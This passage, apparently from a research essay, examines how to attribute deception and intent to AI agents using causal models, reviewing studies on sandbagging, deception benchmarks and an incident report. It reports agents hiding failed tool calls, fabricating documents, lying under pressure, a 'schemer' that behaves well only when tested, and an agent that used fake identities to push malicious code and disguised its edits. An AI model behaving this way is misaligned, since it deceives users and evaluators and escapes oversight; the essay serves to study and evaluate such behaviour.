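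An agent with a mistaken model may have good reason not to believe the human's promise to deploy it even if its capability is high. The agent in the evaluation game thinks that she wants to catch high-capability systems, so the promise looks like bait for an honest answer. Let b be the probability the agent gives to her keeping the promise. By its own model, a high-capability agent that reports "low" is certain to be deployed and earns 1. If it reports "high", it expects to earn b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1, plus any reward for telling the truth. With a reward of 0.05, the agent switches to the truth only if b is above 0.975.

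A larger reward makes the experiment more sensitive. With a reward of 1, the agent switches once b is above one half, and it still lies if there is no promise. But a changed answer is generally better evidence than an unchanged one, which may only mean that the agent distrusted the evaluator. Before concluding anything from an unchanged answer, she should check separately whether the agent expects her to keep her promises.

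The wording of a guarantee also matters, because it may mention a variable the agent's model lacks. Ward and colleagues assume that the observers and the agent share a representation of the environment. Where they don't, such a guarantee will either mean nothing to the agent or teach it something. If the coding agent is told that the dashboard will list no failures whatever the agent does, it learns that there is a dashboard and that somebody looks at it. Its next decision then comes from a different model than the one the evaluator is investigating. The evaluator should start with guarantees about things the agent has already mentioned or responded to, and leave the others until last.

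This gives an order of questions for the sandbagging model. The model may think that deployment depends either directly on its score or on the examiner's opinion of its ability. The table shows what each version of the model should do, assuming it slightly prefers right answers when nothing is at stake and believes what it reads.

| Added to the prompt | Deployment depends on the score | Deployment depends on her opinion |
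| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Answers badly | Answers badly |
| We will deploy you whatever you score | Answers well | Answers well |
| The examiner will see your answers (control) | Answers badly | Answers badly |
| The examiner will think you weak whatever you score | Answers badly | Answers well |

Only the prompt in the last row distinguishes the two versions, but it is also the most likely to introduce the examiner's opinion to a model that had not taken it into account. If the model answers that prompt well, the evaluator should look for other evidence that it was taking the examiner's opinion into account before anyone mentioned it.

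### What a capable agent's behaviour reveals about its model

A more ambitious plan than testing one outcome at a time with a guarantee is to recover the agent's whole causal model from its behaviour and then compute its intentions from that model. Richens and Everitt show that this recovery is possible in principle for an agent that has a known utility and makes a single decision. They assume that one can observe the agent's policy after any of a large family of changes, including interventions on each variable in the environment and lotteries over such interventions. As the odds in a lottery vary, the agent's best decision changes at some point, and one can use that point to work out a probability in its model.

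An agent's bets can reveal what it believes. Suppose the agent that left "low" in a prefilled report because it thought nobody would read it gives probability s to the human relying on the report. We can ask it to bet on whether she will, with a payoff of 1 for being right and 0 otherwise, and tell it that with probability q a new rule will force her to. It should bet that she will once q + (1 − q)s is more than one half. If it switches to betting that she will at q = 0.375, then s is 0.2.

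Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's decisions are optimal after every change in the family, the switching points determine the whole causal structure and all the probabilities among the variables that affect its utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where some variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links. When the agent falls only slightly short of optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

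Missing a weak link could change the verdict on whether an agent deceived. For the agent with the prefilled report, the verdict depended on whether s was 0 or 0.001. In the bet, an agent with s = 0 switches at q = 0.5 and one with s = 0.001 at about 0.4995, a difference nobody could detect in a real system. Unequal stakes would help. If a correct bet that she relies on the report paid 999 and a correct bet that she doesn't paid 1, the agent would be indifferent at exactly s = 0.001, without any new rule. But this only works if the agent handles tiny probabilities consistently.

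A more basic limit is that Richens and Everitt prove their theorems only for tasks in which the decision affects nothing in the environment that in turn affects the utility. This includes betting and classifying images but excludes deception, where the agent's message changes what the listener does and the agent cares about what she does. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if there is a causal path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In the tasks that Richens and Everitt cover, nothing lies between the decision and the utility on such a path, so the agent has nothing to intend as a means. Ward and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt to support inferring intention from behaviour, but the theorems don't yet cover the cases they need. Richens and Everitt expect that they can be extended to those cases.

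In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do let the agent's actions change the environment's state, and they vary the agent's goals instead of the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in and can reach any state from any other. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

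To find the probability P that some action leads to some state, one gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. It is to try the action many times and get that outcome either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's behaviour shows which goal it is pursuing. With P = 0.3 and 99 tries, the median number of successes is 30, so an optimal agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 30, and this gives an estimate of P close to 0.3. For an agent that is good but not perfect, the estimate P̂ satisfies

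$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and no failures beyond the unavoidable ones (δ = 0), the error is at most about 0.065. With δ = 0.5 it is at most about 0.092, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have learned the probability roughly. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.0045, which is more than four times the probability. An agent can therefore do very well at long tasks without having learned that the human relies on one report in a thousand.

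Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at the rate the theorem would predict.

They also prove an exception for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can have a policy that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its behaviour reveals nothing about those probabilities. A system that answers one question at a time may be closer to these agents than to those in the main theorem.

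The main theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the true environment, so it recovers a model of that environment. Richens and colleagues say that recovering the agent's subjective model is not their aim, but they describe a variant that does so, even if that model is wrong. The variant assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, and the same procedure then returns that model. An evaluator needs this variant because she wants a model that matches what the agent represents. The agent that lies in the honesty test fits the assumption, since lying is optimal in the capability test it thinks it is taking. But the variant has to assume that the agent has a model and acts consistently on it, which the main theorem was meant to prove.

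Even a perfectly recovered model may not settle whether the agent deceived, for two reasons. First, Richens and colleagues point out that the probabilities of moving between states usually don't determine whether one variable causes another at the same moment. If the examiner's opinion and the deployment decision arrive together, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether the agent thinks the score affects deployment through that opinion. Second, the theorem shows that one can extract the model from the agent's policy, but Richens and colleagues are careful not to claim that the agent plans with it. This matters because a charge of deception requires that the agent lied because of what it expected the lie to do.

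The agent also can't observe the listener's opinion, and the 2025 theorem requires the agent to observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that restriction, as its title indicates, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty. Extensions like these help with attributing deception only if they can also recover an agent's model when that model is wrong.

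### A causal model from preferences

Economists have long inferred people's beliefs from their choices, without requiring the beliefs to be true. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, do the same for causal models. They start with a decision-maker's preferences over interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5 per cent, borrow a million dollars". Someone who thinks setting Y to y already makes Z equal to z won't care whether anyone also sets Z to z, so indifference between the two interventions reveals a causal belief.

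They prove that a decision-maker's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when one can represent them by a causal model, a probability for each context and a utility, with the decision-maker preferring whatever has higher expected utility. One axiom requires that the causal beliefs contain no loops. Another rules out uncertainty about the equations, so any doubt must be about the context. An agent unsure whether the examiner reads its report could still fit, if whether she reads it depends on a variable outside the model. The axioms are conditions on choices, so one can test them. If the choices violate the axioms, no causal model of this kind explains the decision-maker's behaviour.

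In general, many causal models fit the same preferences. For example, if the sandbagging agent thinks that deployment depends on the examiner's opinion, it is indifferent between answering badly and answering badly while having her think it weak, but it prefers either to answering badly while having her think it strong. Its preferences show that it expects bad answers to make her think it weak. If it thinks that deployment depends only on the score, it is indifferent among all three. Its preferences then fit a causal model in which bad answers make her think it weak just as well as one in which they make her think it strong.

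Halpern and Piermont prove that the model is unique exactly when, for every intervention and every other variable, only one value passes the indifference test. This condition is strong, since it amounts to caring about the value of every variable. Even when it holds, the model is unique only for contexts that the decision-maker takes seriously enough to affect its choices. When the model isn't unique, the ambiguity is a real obstacle to judging what the agent believed, but less of a problem for judging what it intended. The agent's preferences fail to determine the examiner's opinion in the model only when the agent doesn't care about that opinion, even as a means, and in that case it didn't intend to change it.

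Richens and colleagues object more generally that theorems of this kind may let one assign a world model and a utility to a policy that picks actions at random, which clearly wouldn't show that the policy had learned anything. They add that most current AI systems don't satisfy the rationality assumptions of the classic theorems in this tradition. The method is also hard to apply because it requires the agent's preferences among options it will never have, such as setting an examiner's opinion directly, whereas a policy reveals only the option the agent likes best. One could ask a language model about such options, but its answers would be statements about hypothetical choices.

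Halpern and Piermont also fix the list of variables before looking at any preferences. If the evaluator's list has one variable for both the pedestrian and the uncle, the evaluator cannot learn from the procedure that Louis's model has two.

### Which variables, and which system

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to derive even the decision and utility labels from experiments instead of assuming them in advance. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on slippery ice chooses left or right, ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and finds cheese on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse notices, it starts choosing left.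 A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it won't adapt when the pipe gets wider.

To describe such experiments, they pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which represents how that variable generally behaves, such as how slippery the ice is or how often the cheese is on the right. Changing a mechanism means changing it over many trials, so the mouse has time to learn. An evaluator could also convey a guarantee this way. If the agent distrusts promises of deployment, the evaluator could deploy it every time, whatever it reports, until it learns that its reports make no difference.

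The results depend on how the experimenter sets up the model. Kenton and colleagues must assume a definite procedure for measuring and setting each variable, including the mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example when the model includes mechanism variables but not when it omits them, although the two versions are essentially the same causal model. The paper avoids this problem by defining goal-directedness in ordinary causal models and making it a matter of degree.

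The experimenter also has to decide what to count as part of the system. Reversing a heater so that it cools the room doesn't change what the thermostat does, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. After training, the policy won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the change had been present during training.

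An evaluator who guarantees an outcome by retraining can therefore test the training process instead of the original agent. Suppose a frozen agent files false reports, and its developer retrains it in a setting where deployment is certain. If the retrained agent reports truthfully, that shows that the training process was sensitive to deployment, but not that the original agent had any model of deployment when it filed the false reports. The case is less clear-cut for language models, whose weights are also frozen but which can respond to a guarantee in the prompt. A change of answer there does count as the model's own.

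### Evidence from inside the network

Looking inside the network avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers train a probe, usually a small model, to read a feature of the world from the network's internal activations, then edit those activations to see whether the output changes to match. Richens and Everitt cite work on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data.

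Changing the agent's internal representations could test a charge of deception without relying on the agent to believe what it is told. If one could find where the sandbagging model represents whether it will be deployed, one could set that to "yes" and see whether it starts answering well. A probe may also find knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a good model but poor planning can fail their competence condition, so their method isn't guaranteed to recover what the agent knows.

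Behavioural evidence is available even when a developer keeps the weights private. The same procedure also works for any agent that meets the assumptions, whereas a probe may need retraining whenever the network or its environment changes. Most probes also recover only the state of the world at a given moment, such as where the pieces are on a board, but an intention depends on how the agent expects its actions to change that state. Finding "the examiner thinks I am weak" with a probe would not show whether the agent expected its answers to cause that belief.

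Richens and colleagues raise the further worry that, because the researcher chooses what the probe looks for, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe, or in both together. This is again the mistake of attributing the evaluator's variables to the agent, in a form that is harder to spot. They also warn of circular reasoning, since requiring an agent to respond sensibly to edits of its world model comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. Circularity is less of a problem for an evaluator who only wants to know which model the agent has than for a theorist. But the first worry still affects her. If she edits the supposed representation of deployment and the answers stay bad, she can't tell whether the agent was indifferent to deployment or the edit changed something that only her probe treats as deployment.

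## Judging language models in tests whose scenarios are invented

Much of the evidence that language models lie comes from staged tests. Researchers write a scenario in which lying would be to the language model's advantage and see how it answers. Usually the person it would be lying to doesn't exist. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a scenario in which the language model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. Something has gone wrong there that only the agent knows about. When the President came to inspect and asked whether the documents were still secure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were.

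No President read the reply, so in the environment's model nobody acquired a false belief about the documents. The second clause of the definition therefore fails, and would have failed however well Gemini lied. A test like this can show at most an attempted deception, and only if Gemini's own causal model contained a President whom the reply could mislead. If Gemini took the prompt as a request for a fictional scene and expected its reader to know this, it was not attempting to deceive, just as a novelist isn't when she writes a liar's dialogue.

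### The listener and the facts

Some tests invent less than this. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models 200 office tasks, such as answering a question about an attached file, or finding a document online, downloading it and analysing it. They then put obstacles in the way, for instance by disabling the tool that opens the file. The user was invented, but the agent really did fail to open the file. Guo and colleagues count the agent's final report as deceptive when

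$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

Here g is the user's goal, R_f is the report, τ is the full record of what the agent did, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds exactly when the report describes a success and the record shows a failure. In practice GPT-5, as the judge, checked simpler things, such as whether the report mentioned the broken tool.

With the file-reading tool disabled, the agents did not disclose this in 62.5 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2. When the document they had to download did not exist, in 45 per cent of cases they wrote a fake one without indicating that it was fake. GPT-5 scored zero on that measure because it consistently labelled the files it made up as synthetic. These verdicts all use the environment's causal model, and an outsider with the logs could check each one, but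 the inequality does not include what the agent believed or wanted.

Other researchers use a second language model as the listener. The definition from Sahbane and colleagues lets T be a program, so the second model can count as the one deceived. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had one agent ask an overseer agent to approve something the overseer had grounds to reject under its policy document, such as code with a security flaw. Telling the first agent to use deception raised the approval rate by an average of 31 percentage points across three settings. Some of that increase comes from persistence, because the agent told to deceive could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison conversations ended at the overseer's first decision.

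In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its true abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' public claims, and an auditor, who saw everything and marked the false claims. Bidders without permission to lie still made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-round sessions, depending on the language model.

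In the bidding tests, the client really chooses a bidder, but the bidders' abilities are fictional. A promise to deliver in two weeks is false only because the bidder's private description gives a longer timeline, and no company exists to miss the deadline. So "the environment" can mean the test, which determines whether a claim won the contract, or the story, which determines whether the claim was false. An evaluator can use both, as long as she doesn't assume that the bidder believes the story too. A bidder that treats its private description as part of a role contradicts the description when it exaggerates, but may not contradict anything it believes.

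### What the language model believed

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a language model says with what it believes. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, has about 1,500 examples, including the White House scenario. In most of them, one prompt pressures the language model to say something false, and others ask it about the same fact neutrally. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers agree, they treat them as the language model's belief, and they count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

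A language model that repeats its own mistake is therefore honest by this standard, just as George did not deceive Hillary under the mixed rule. Ren and colleagues wanted to separate honesty from knowledge. They found that language models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest (the rank correlations with computing power were 0.87 and −0.60). Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of examples and Grok 2 in 63 per cent. Newer systems have since replaced all of those tested.

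If a language model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, MASK treats it as having no belief and records no lie. One of the agents in the study by Guo and colleagues looked for the dose of a drug, logged that it had found none, and reported a specific number anyway. It presumably had no belief about the right dose, so by MASK's rule it didn't lie about the dose. The three-clause definition, however, requires only that the agent not believe what it says, a condition this agent presumably met. The disagreement disappears if both standards are applied to the agent's implied claim that the number came from a proper source, because its own log shows that it had found nothing.

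*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of MASK's six categories has no neutral questions because the prompt supplies the facts. The White House scenario belongs to this category. An evaluator who calls Gemini's reply dishonest must assume that Gemini believed the prompt, and so attributes the story to Gemini's causal model without checking that it was there.

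An evaluator can also ask the agent whether it said anything it believed to be false, as Smith and colleagues did after each conversation. Among agents told to deceive, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acknowledged its false claims every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged them 18 per cent of the time. An agent that doesn't acknowledge a false claim may have believed it, may have regarded it as part of the exercise, or may be lying again. When Smith and colleagues estimate the effect of attempted deception, they include only conversations with both a false claim and an acknowledgement, and they note that this favours the more candid agents. As a standard for attributing deception, this requirement would miss agents that deceive and then lie about it.

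Ying and colleagues compared the bidders' assessments of their own honesty with the auditor's. Bidders that had revised their strategy once without steering recognised all of their own false claims. After the researchers steered them towards deception, Gemini recognised 67 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent. Ying and colleagues interpret this as self-deception, but the bidders could equally have been concealing their dishonesty, or have come to see exaggeration as normal in bidding rather than dishonest. These explanations lead to different verdicts under the third clause, because a bidder that had deceived itself would believe what it told the client.

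### What it was trying to do

Ren and colleagues adopt a definition of lying that requires an intent to make the receiver believe the statement. They don't test for this intent, but say they built it into the examples. They chose situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead somebody, such as a press release, and left out silly requests, such as claiming that the Moon is made of cheese. The language model's intent is therefore an assumption in the evaluator's causal model. Ren and colleagues also measured how much each language model values honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, and found that models that value them more lie less. But a general preference for honest outcomes doesn't show what a language model intended in a particular reply.

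When Smith and colleagues tell an agent to deceive, they supply the intent. The most informative agents in their study may be those told to persuade the overseer without making anything up, because the researchers gave them the goal but the agents chose to pursue it with false claims. These agents made false claims in 57 per cent of conversations, compared with 3.5 per cent among agents with no instruction to influence the overseer.

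Guo and colleagues leave intent out of their definition. They suggest that the behaviour can arise without any aim to deceive, because training rewards answers that look complete and an agent may treat a failed download as a minor glitch. In one follow-up experiment, they removed the requirement, common in the file-reading tasks, to answer in a fixed format such as one option from a list. The rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for a DeepSeek model and from 95 to 72.5 per cent for Kimi K2. An agent given a list of options may see no way to answer honestly, and in that case it hasn't chosen deception over honesty. In another experiment, they told agents not to guess and to report anything that went wrong, and the DeepSeek model's rate fell from 63.8 to 25 per cent. The remaining cases are hard to explain as a misunderstanding about what the user wanted to hear.

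The test for behavioural intention requires guaranteeing an outcome, which neither experiment does. An experimenter could guarantee one by telling the agent that the user will accept the work whatever the report contains. If the agent then admits the failure, it had been hiding it so that the user would accept the work.

The reflections that Ying and colleagues collected are the most direct evidence of intent in these studies. After each session, every bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. Without steering toward or away from deception, Gemini chose deception in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. A bidder that writes down a plan to win by misleading the client has stated both the means and the end. But it writes the reflection after the session, so the reflection is better evidence about later bids than about the ones it reviews.

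| Study | Listener | Source of the true answer | Evidence of belief | Evidence of intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues | Invented user | Record of the agent's actions | Log entries in some cases | None |
| Ren and colleagues | Invented | The language model's own neutral answers, or the prompt | The same neutral answers | Assumed from the scenario |
| Smith and colleagues | Another language model | Scenario documents | Self-report afterwards | Instructions from the researchers |
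| Ying and colleagues | Another language model | Private descriptions | Self-assessment | Written reflections |

### Role-play and beliefs that change with the prompt

Gemini's reply to the President contained stage directions about the guard's posture and expression. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes this as a sign that Gemini was writing fiction. When the researchers followed MASK prompts by telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asking it to describe itself, it almost always dropped the character.

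Gemini behaved differently when a system prompt told it that it was Qwen, another company's language model. It insisted that it was Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to persuade otherwise. A prompt telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they doubt that Gemini was merely following instructions and conclude that the plain prompt probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, Gemini was sincere when it told a user that it was Qwen, and it misled the user unwittingly.

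The same false sentence can therefore be a lie, a line in a play or an honest mistake. MASK's neutral questions don't always show which it is, because the language model answers them without the pressure prompt, which may change what it believes. Asking in the original conversation doesn't help much either, since a language model that is keeping up a lie will lie again.

Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They avoided prompts that claim new evidence, kept to verifiable facts, and tried to set their examples in years that the training data covers, so that the prompts would be unlikely to change the language model's beliefs. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a prompt meant to take it out of character, whether its earlier statement was true. Where MASK had recorded an honest statement or a lie, GPT-4o's answer matched that label in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is a fair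 reply to the worry that the pressure had changed GPT-4o's beliefs, but an incomplete one, because the follow-up question changes the context again. It is a weak reply to the worry about role-play, because a model that had been playing a role could also say afterwards that its statement was false.

Guaranteeing the outcome also doesn't show whether a language model is lying or playing a character who lies. Suppose we tell Gemini that the President will be reassured whatever the guard answers. The guard then has no reason to lie, and a model that writes him consistently will have him confess. The changed answer shows that the guard intended to reassure the President, but Gemini may have intended only to write a convincing guard.

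*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers several ways around these problems. One is to look only for statements that the language model knows to be false, rather than for deception. Researchers then don't have to establish intent, but it is still unclear whether a sentence in a story is false at all. Another is to read the model's written reasoning, which is usually good evidence when it states an intention to deceive. This misses deception that the model doesn't write down, and a model playing a liar could presumably write out the liar's plan too. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model so that they know in advance what it believes, but to check whether the training worked, they need the same tools they would otherwise use to find out its beliefs.

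Looking at what agents do seems more promising. People are easiest to convict of deceit when their actions contradict their words, and a chatbot that only talks offers no such contrast. An agent that saves a fake document under the requested file name and reports a successful download does. The scenarios in the study by Guo and colleagues also give it little reason to act a part, since broken tools are ordinary and nobody asks it to be a character. (Gemini and GPT-5 drafted those scenarios, however, and Ren and colleagues avoided machine-written prompts because their stock names and details can give a test away.)

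Role-played lies still matter. Some of MASK's examples involve requests for disinformation that somebody could publish, and it would mislead readers whatever the language model thought it was doing. Researchers therefore have a reason to measure how readily a language model produces such text, but they should report the result as willingness to write falsehoods on request, since the deceptive aim may be the requester's.

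### Language models that suspect a test

Language models often find these scenarios unconvincing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* showed four Google models the system prompts from MASK, along with system prompts written by real developers, and asked whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use. All of the models except Gemma, the smallest family, found most categories of MASK much less plausible than the developers' prompts.

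A question like that may itself create the suspicion, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the prompt's writer most likely had. For MASK prompts it very often answered AI safety researcher or machine learning engineer, but it seldom did so for real prompts. This question is less leading, but it still made Gemini think about who wrote the prompt. The answers don't show whether Gemini is suspicious when nobody asks, which matters more because an agent acts on the causal model it has at the time.

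Smith and colleagues did not control for agents' suspicion that they were in a test. They point out that a suspicious agent may behave better because of its safety training, or less carefully because it sees no real consequences. An example with invented numbers shows how badly a test can then mislead. Let r be the probability the agent assigns to the listener being real.

- The schemer gains 1 from fooling a real listener and loses 4 if examiners catch it lying in a test. Lying is worth r − 4(1 − r) to it, so it lies only if r is above 0.8.
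- The actor gains 1 from playing its part well, which requires a lie, and loses 4 if a real person is fooled. Lying is worth 1 − 4r to it, so it lies only if r is below 0.25.

The actor lies in an obviously artificial test, where r = 0.1, but not to real users, where r = 0.9. The schemer does the opposite, so anyone who chose between them by their lie rates in the test would choose the schemer.

The actor's lie in the test is not an attempted deception. The actor is worse off if it fools a real listener, so guaranteeing that the part goes well is enough to make honesty as good as lying. Minimality therefore excludes the listener's belief from what the actor intends. If the actor gained anything from fooling a real listener, it would count as intending to do so for any r above 0, like the agent with the prefilled report.

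By Sahbane and colleagues' definition, the schemer deceives the examiner about how it behaves, even though its answers in the test are true. Telling the truth earns it 0, and lying at r = 0.1 would earn it −3.5. If the examiner were certain to pass it, lying would earn it 0.1, so it would lie. By the intention test, it therefore told the truth in order to pass. The examiner is real, and she passes it because she falsely believes that it would be honest with real users too. A lie rate misses this deception because it measures only what the agent says to the invented victim, whom nobody can deceive.

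An agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects some verdicts more than others, depending on the standard the test uses. If an agent reports a successful download and the log shows otherwise, the report is false whether or not the agent suspected a test. The findings of Guo and colleagues about false reports therefore stand, although the rates might be different with real users. MASK's verdict that a statement contradicts the agent's belief also holds. But Ren and colleagues designed the examples to include an intent to mislead, and that intent is missing if the agent thinks nobody is listening. Suspicion affects self-reports and reflections most. An agent that suspects a test may confess because it thinks the researchers want a confession, or plan to deceive because it thinks the contest is a game.

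### A real person whom the agent may take for simulated

An agent can also mistake real people for invented ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the abilities of new AI systems. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a test in which AISI gave seven language models a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test that affected or targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

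In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It created several fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, a real person, to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI writes that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

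AISI cannot say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test, or when it understood that it was acting in the real world. It calls the evidence so far a "mixed picture". An extract from the technical report, quoted by the blogger Willison, also leaves it uncertain whether the agent recognised that it was acting against real people.

The environment's model settles some of this. The maintainer existed, and the agent failed to convince the reviewers that the code was harmless. It isn't clear from AISI's summary whether the maintainer believed the fake identities were separate people, so that part of the deception may have succeeded for a while.

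The agent's own causal model is harder to establish, but its behaviour narrows the possibilities. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at a visibly sceptical owner, it has probably learned a trick and has no model of what she believes. The agent in AISI's test changed its behaviour when people became suspicious, which is evidence that its causal model included someone whose opinion of the code, and of the people asking for it, affected whether the code was accepted.

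It is not evidence that the agent thought this somebody was human. The agent might have thought the maintainer was a program that AISI had written to play the part. That would still be attempted deception under the definition from Sahbane and colleagues, because T may be a program and the agent would still be trying to obtain a decision by creating a false belief. The President's case is different, since nothing in the test depended on what he thought and Gemini could produce the whole scene without modelling a listener. The doubt about the agent's beliefs therefore leaves the charge of attempted deception mostly intact, but we still don't know whether the agent meant to deceive a person, which most people would want to know before deciding how alarmed to be.

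The answer may also differ from one action to the next. The agent could have believed at first that everything it met was part of the challenge, then learned otherwise from the public objections. An investigator should therefore look for when its messages or reasoning first treated the maintainer as a real person, and judge its actions before and after that point separately.

In some runs a faulty prompt misled the agent into believing that it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the challenge. This helps explain why it looked outside the simulated network, but doesn't show whom it thought it was dealing with there. Some agents that had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly also went outside the network. AISI cautions that it saw few events, and under unusual conditions, so the report is better evidence that such behaviour is possible than of how common it is.

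### What a test report should state

Developers' own documents have used different standards under similar names. Ren and colleagues criticise Anthropic's 2023 document on its Claude models for defining honesty as "providing accurate and factual information", which they say tests knowledge rather than honesty. Guo and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI tested its systems with sabotaged tools and impossible instructions, a method similar to their own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that xAI's risk management framework uses MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. A drop in "deception" from 40 to 20 per cent could therefore mean that a system knows more, reports its failures more often or contradicts its own beliefs less often, depending on the standard used.

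A reader can only interpret such a number if the report includes the following:

- who the listener was: a real person, another language model, or a character whom nobody played
- the proposition at issue, and whether a record, a document or the prompt itself determined that it was false
- how the researchers established what the system believed, in which context, and what they did with cases where it had no stable belief
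- whether the prompt ordered, permitted or forbade deception, and what evidence of intent there is beyond the scenario
- whether the system found the scenario believable, compared with prompts from real use, and whether its behaviour changed when the researchers made the scenario more realistic
- what the listener, if there was one, did as a result, and what it did when nobody tried to influence it

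The report should also claim no more than that evidence supports. For the White House scenario, it would be accurate to report that Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted a fact in its prompt while speaking as a character to a fictional President. The style of the reply suggests that the model was writing fiction, and the test did not establish that it attempted to deceive anyone. For the software project, it would be accurate to report that an agent used fake identities to seek a real maintainer's approval for malicious code, that it adapted when challenged, and that the attempt failed. The report should also state that it is undetermined whether the agent knew the maintainer was a person.

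## When the agent's model is wrong and should have been better

The mixed rule uses the agent's own model for intention and disbelief, so it clears some troubling agents of deception. An agent that has come to believe its own falsehoods isn't lying when it repeats them, and an agent that never represented its listeners can't have intended to mislead them. If the bidding agents that failed to recognise their own false claims had really come to believe them, they would no longer have been deceiving the client, even though the client would have been just as badly informed.

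Criminal intent raises the same difficulty. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) finds it conceivable that an algorithm might avoid intending a result by misjudging how likely it is. Ashton thinks it more likely that an algorithm won't predict results at all. In model-free reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns which actions tend to be rewarded without learning to predict their effects. Agents could also come to hold false beliefs that excuse them without anyone planning it, if a developer retrained every agent it caught deceiving but kept those that sincerely believed convenient falsehoods.

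One response is to judge the agent by a fourth model, the one it ought to have had. Take the agent that left the word "low" in a prefilled capability field because it thought nobody read the report. Say that the first page of the form explains that the human decides about deployment from that field, and the agent skipped the page. In its own model, leaving the field alone affected nobody. In the model it would have had after reading the first page, leaving the field alone misleads her. (The fourth model needn't be correct. If the first page were out of date, the agent ought to have believed something false.)

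### Degree of blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern distinguish an act's actual effects from the effects the agent could expect. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 0 if the act didn't cause it, and otherwise 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one vote, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

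This calculation takes the facts as known, but the agent may not have known them when it acted. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an act's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, using the agent's epistemic state just before the act:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{(M,u)} \Pr(M,u)\cdot \text{responsibility in } (M,u)$$

Each pair (M, u) is a causal model and a context that the agent considers possible, and Pr is the probability the agent gives to that pair.

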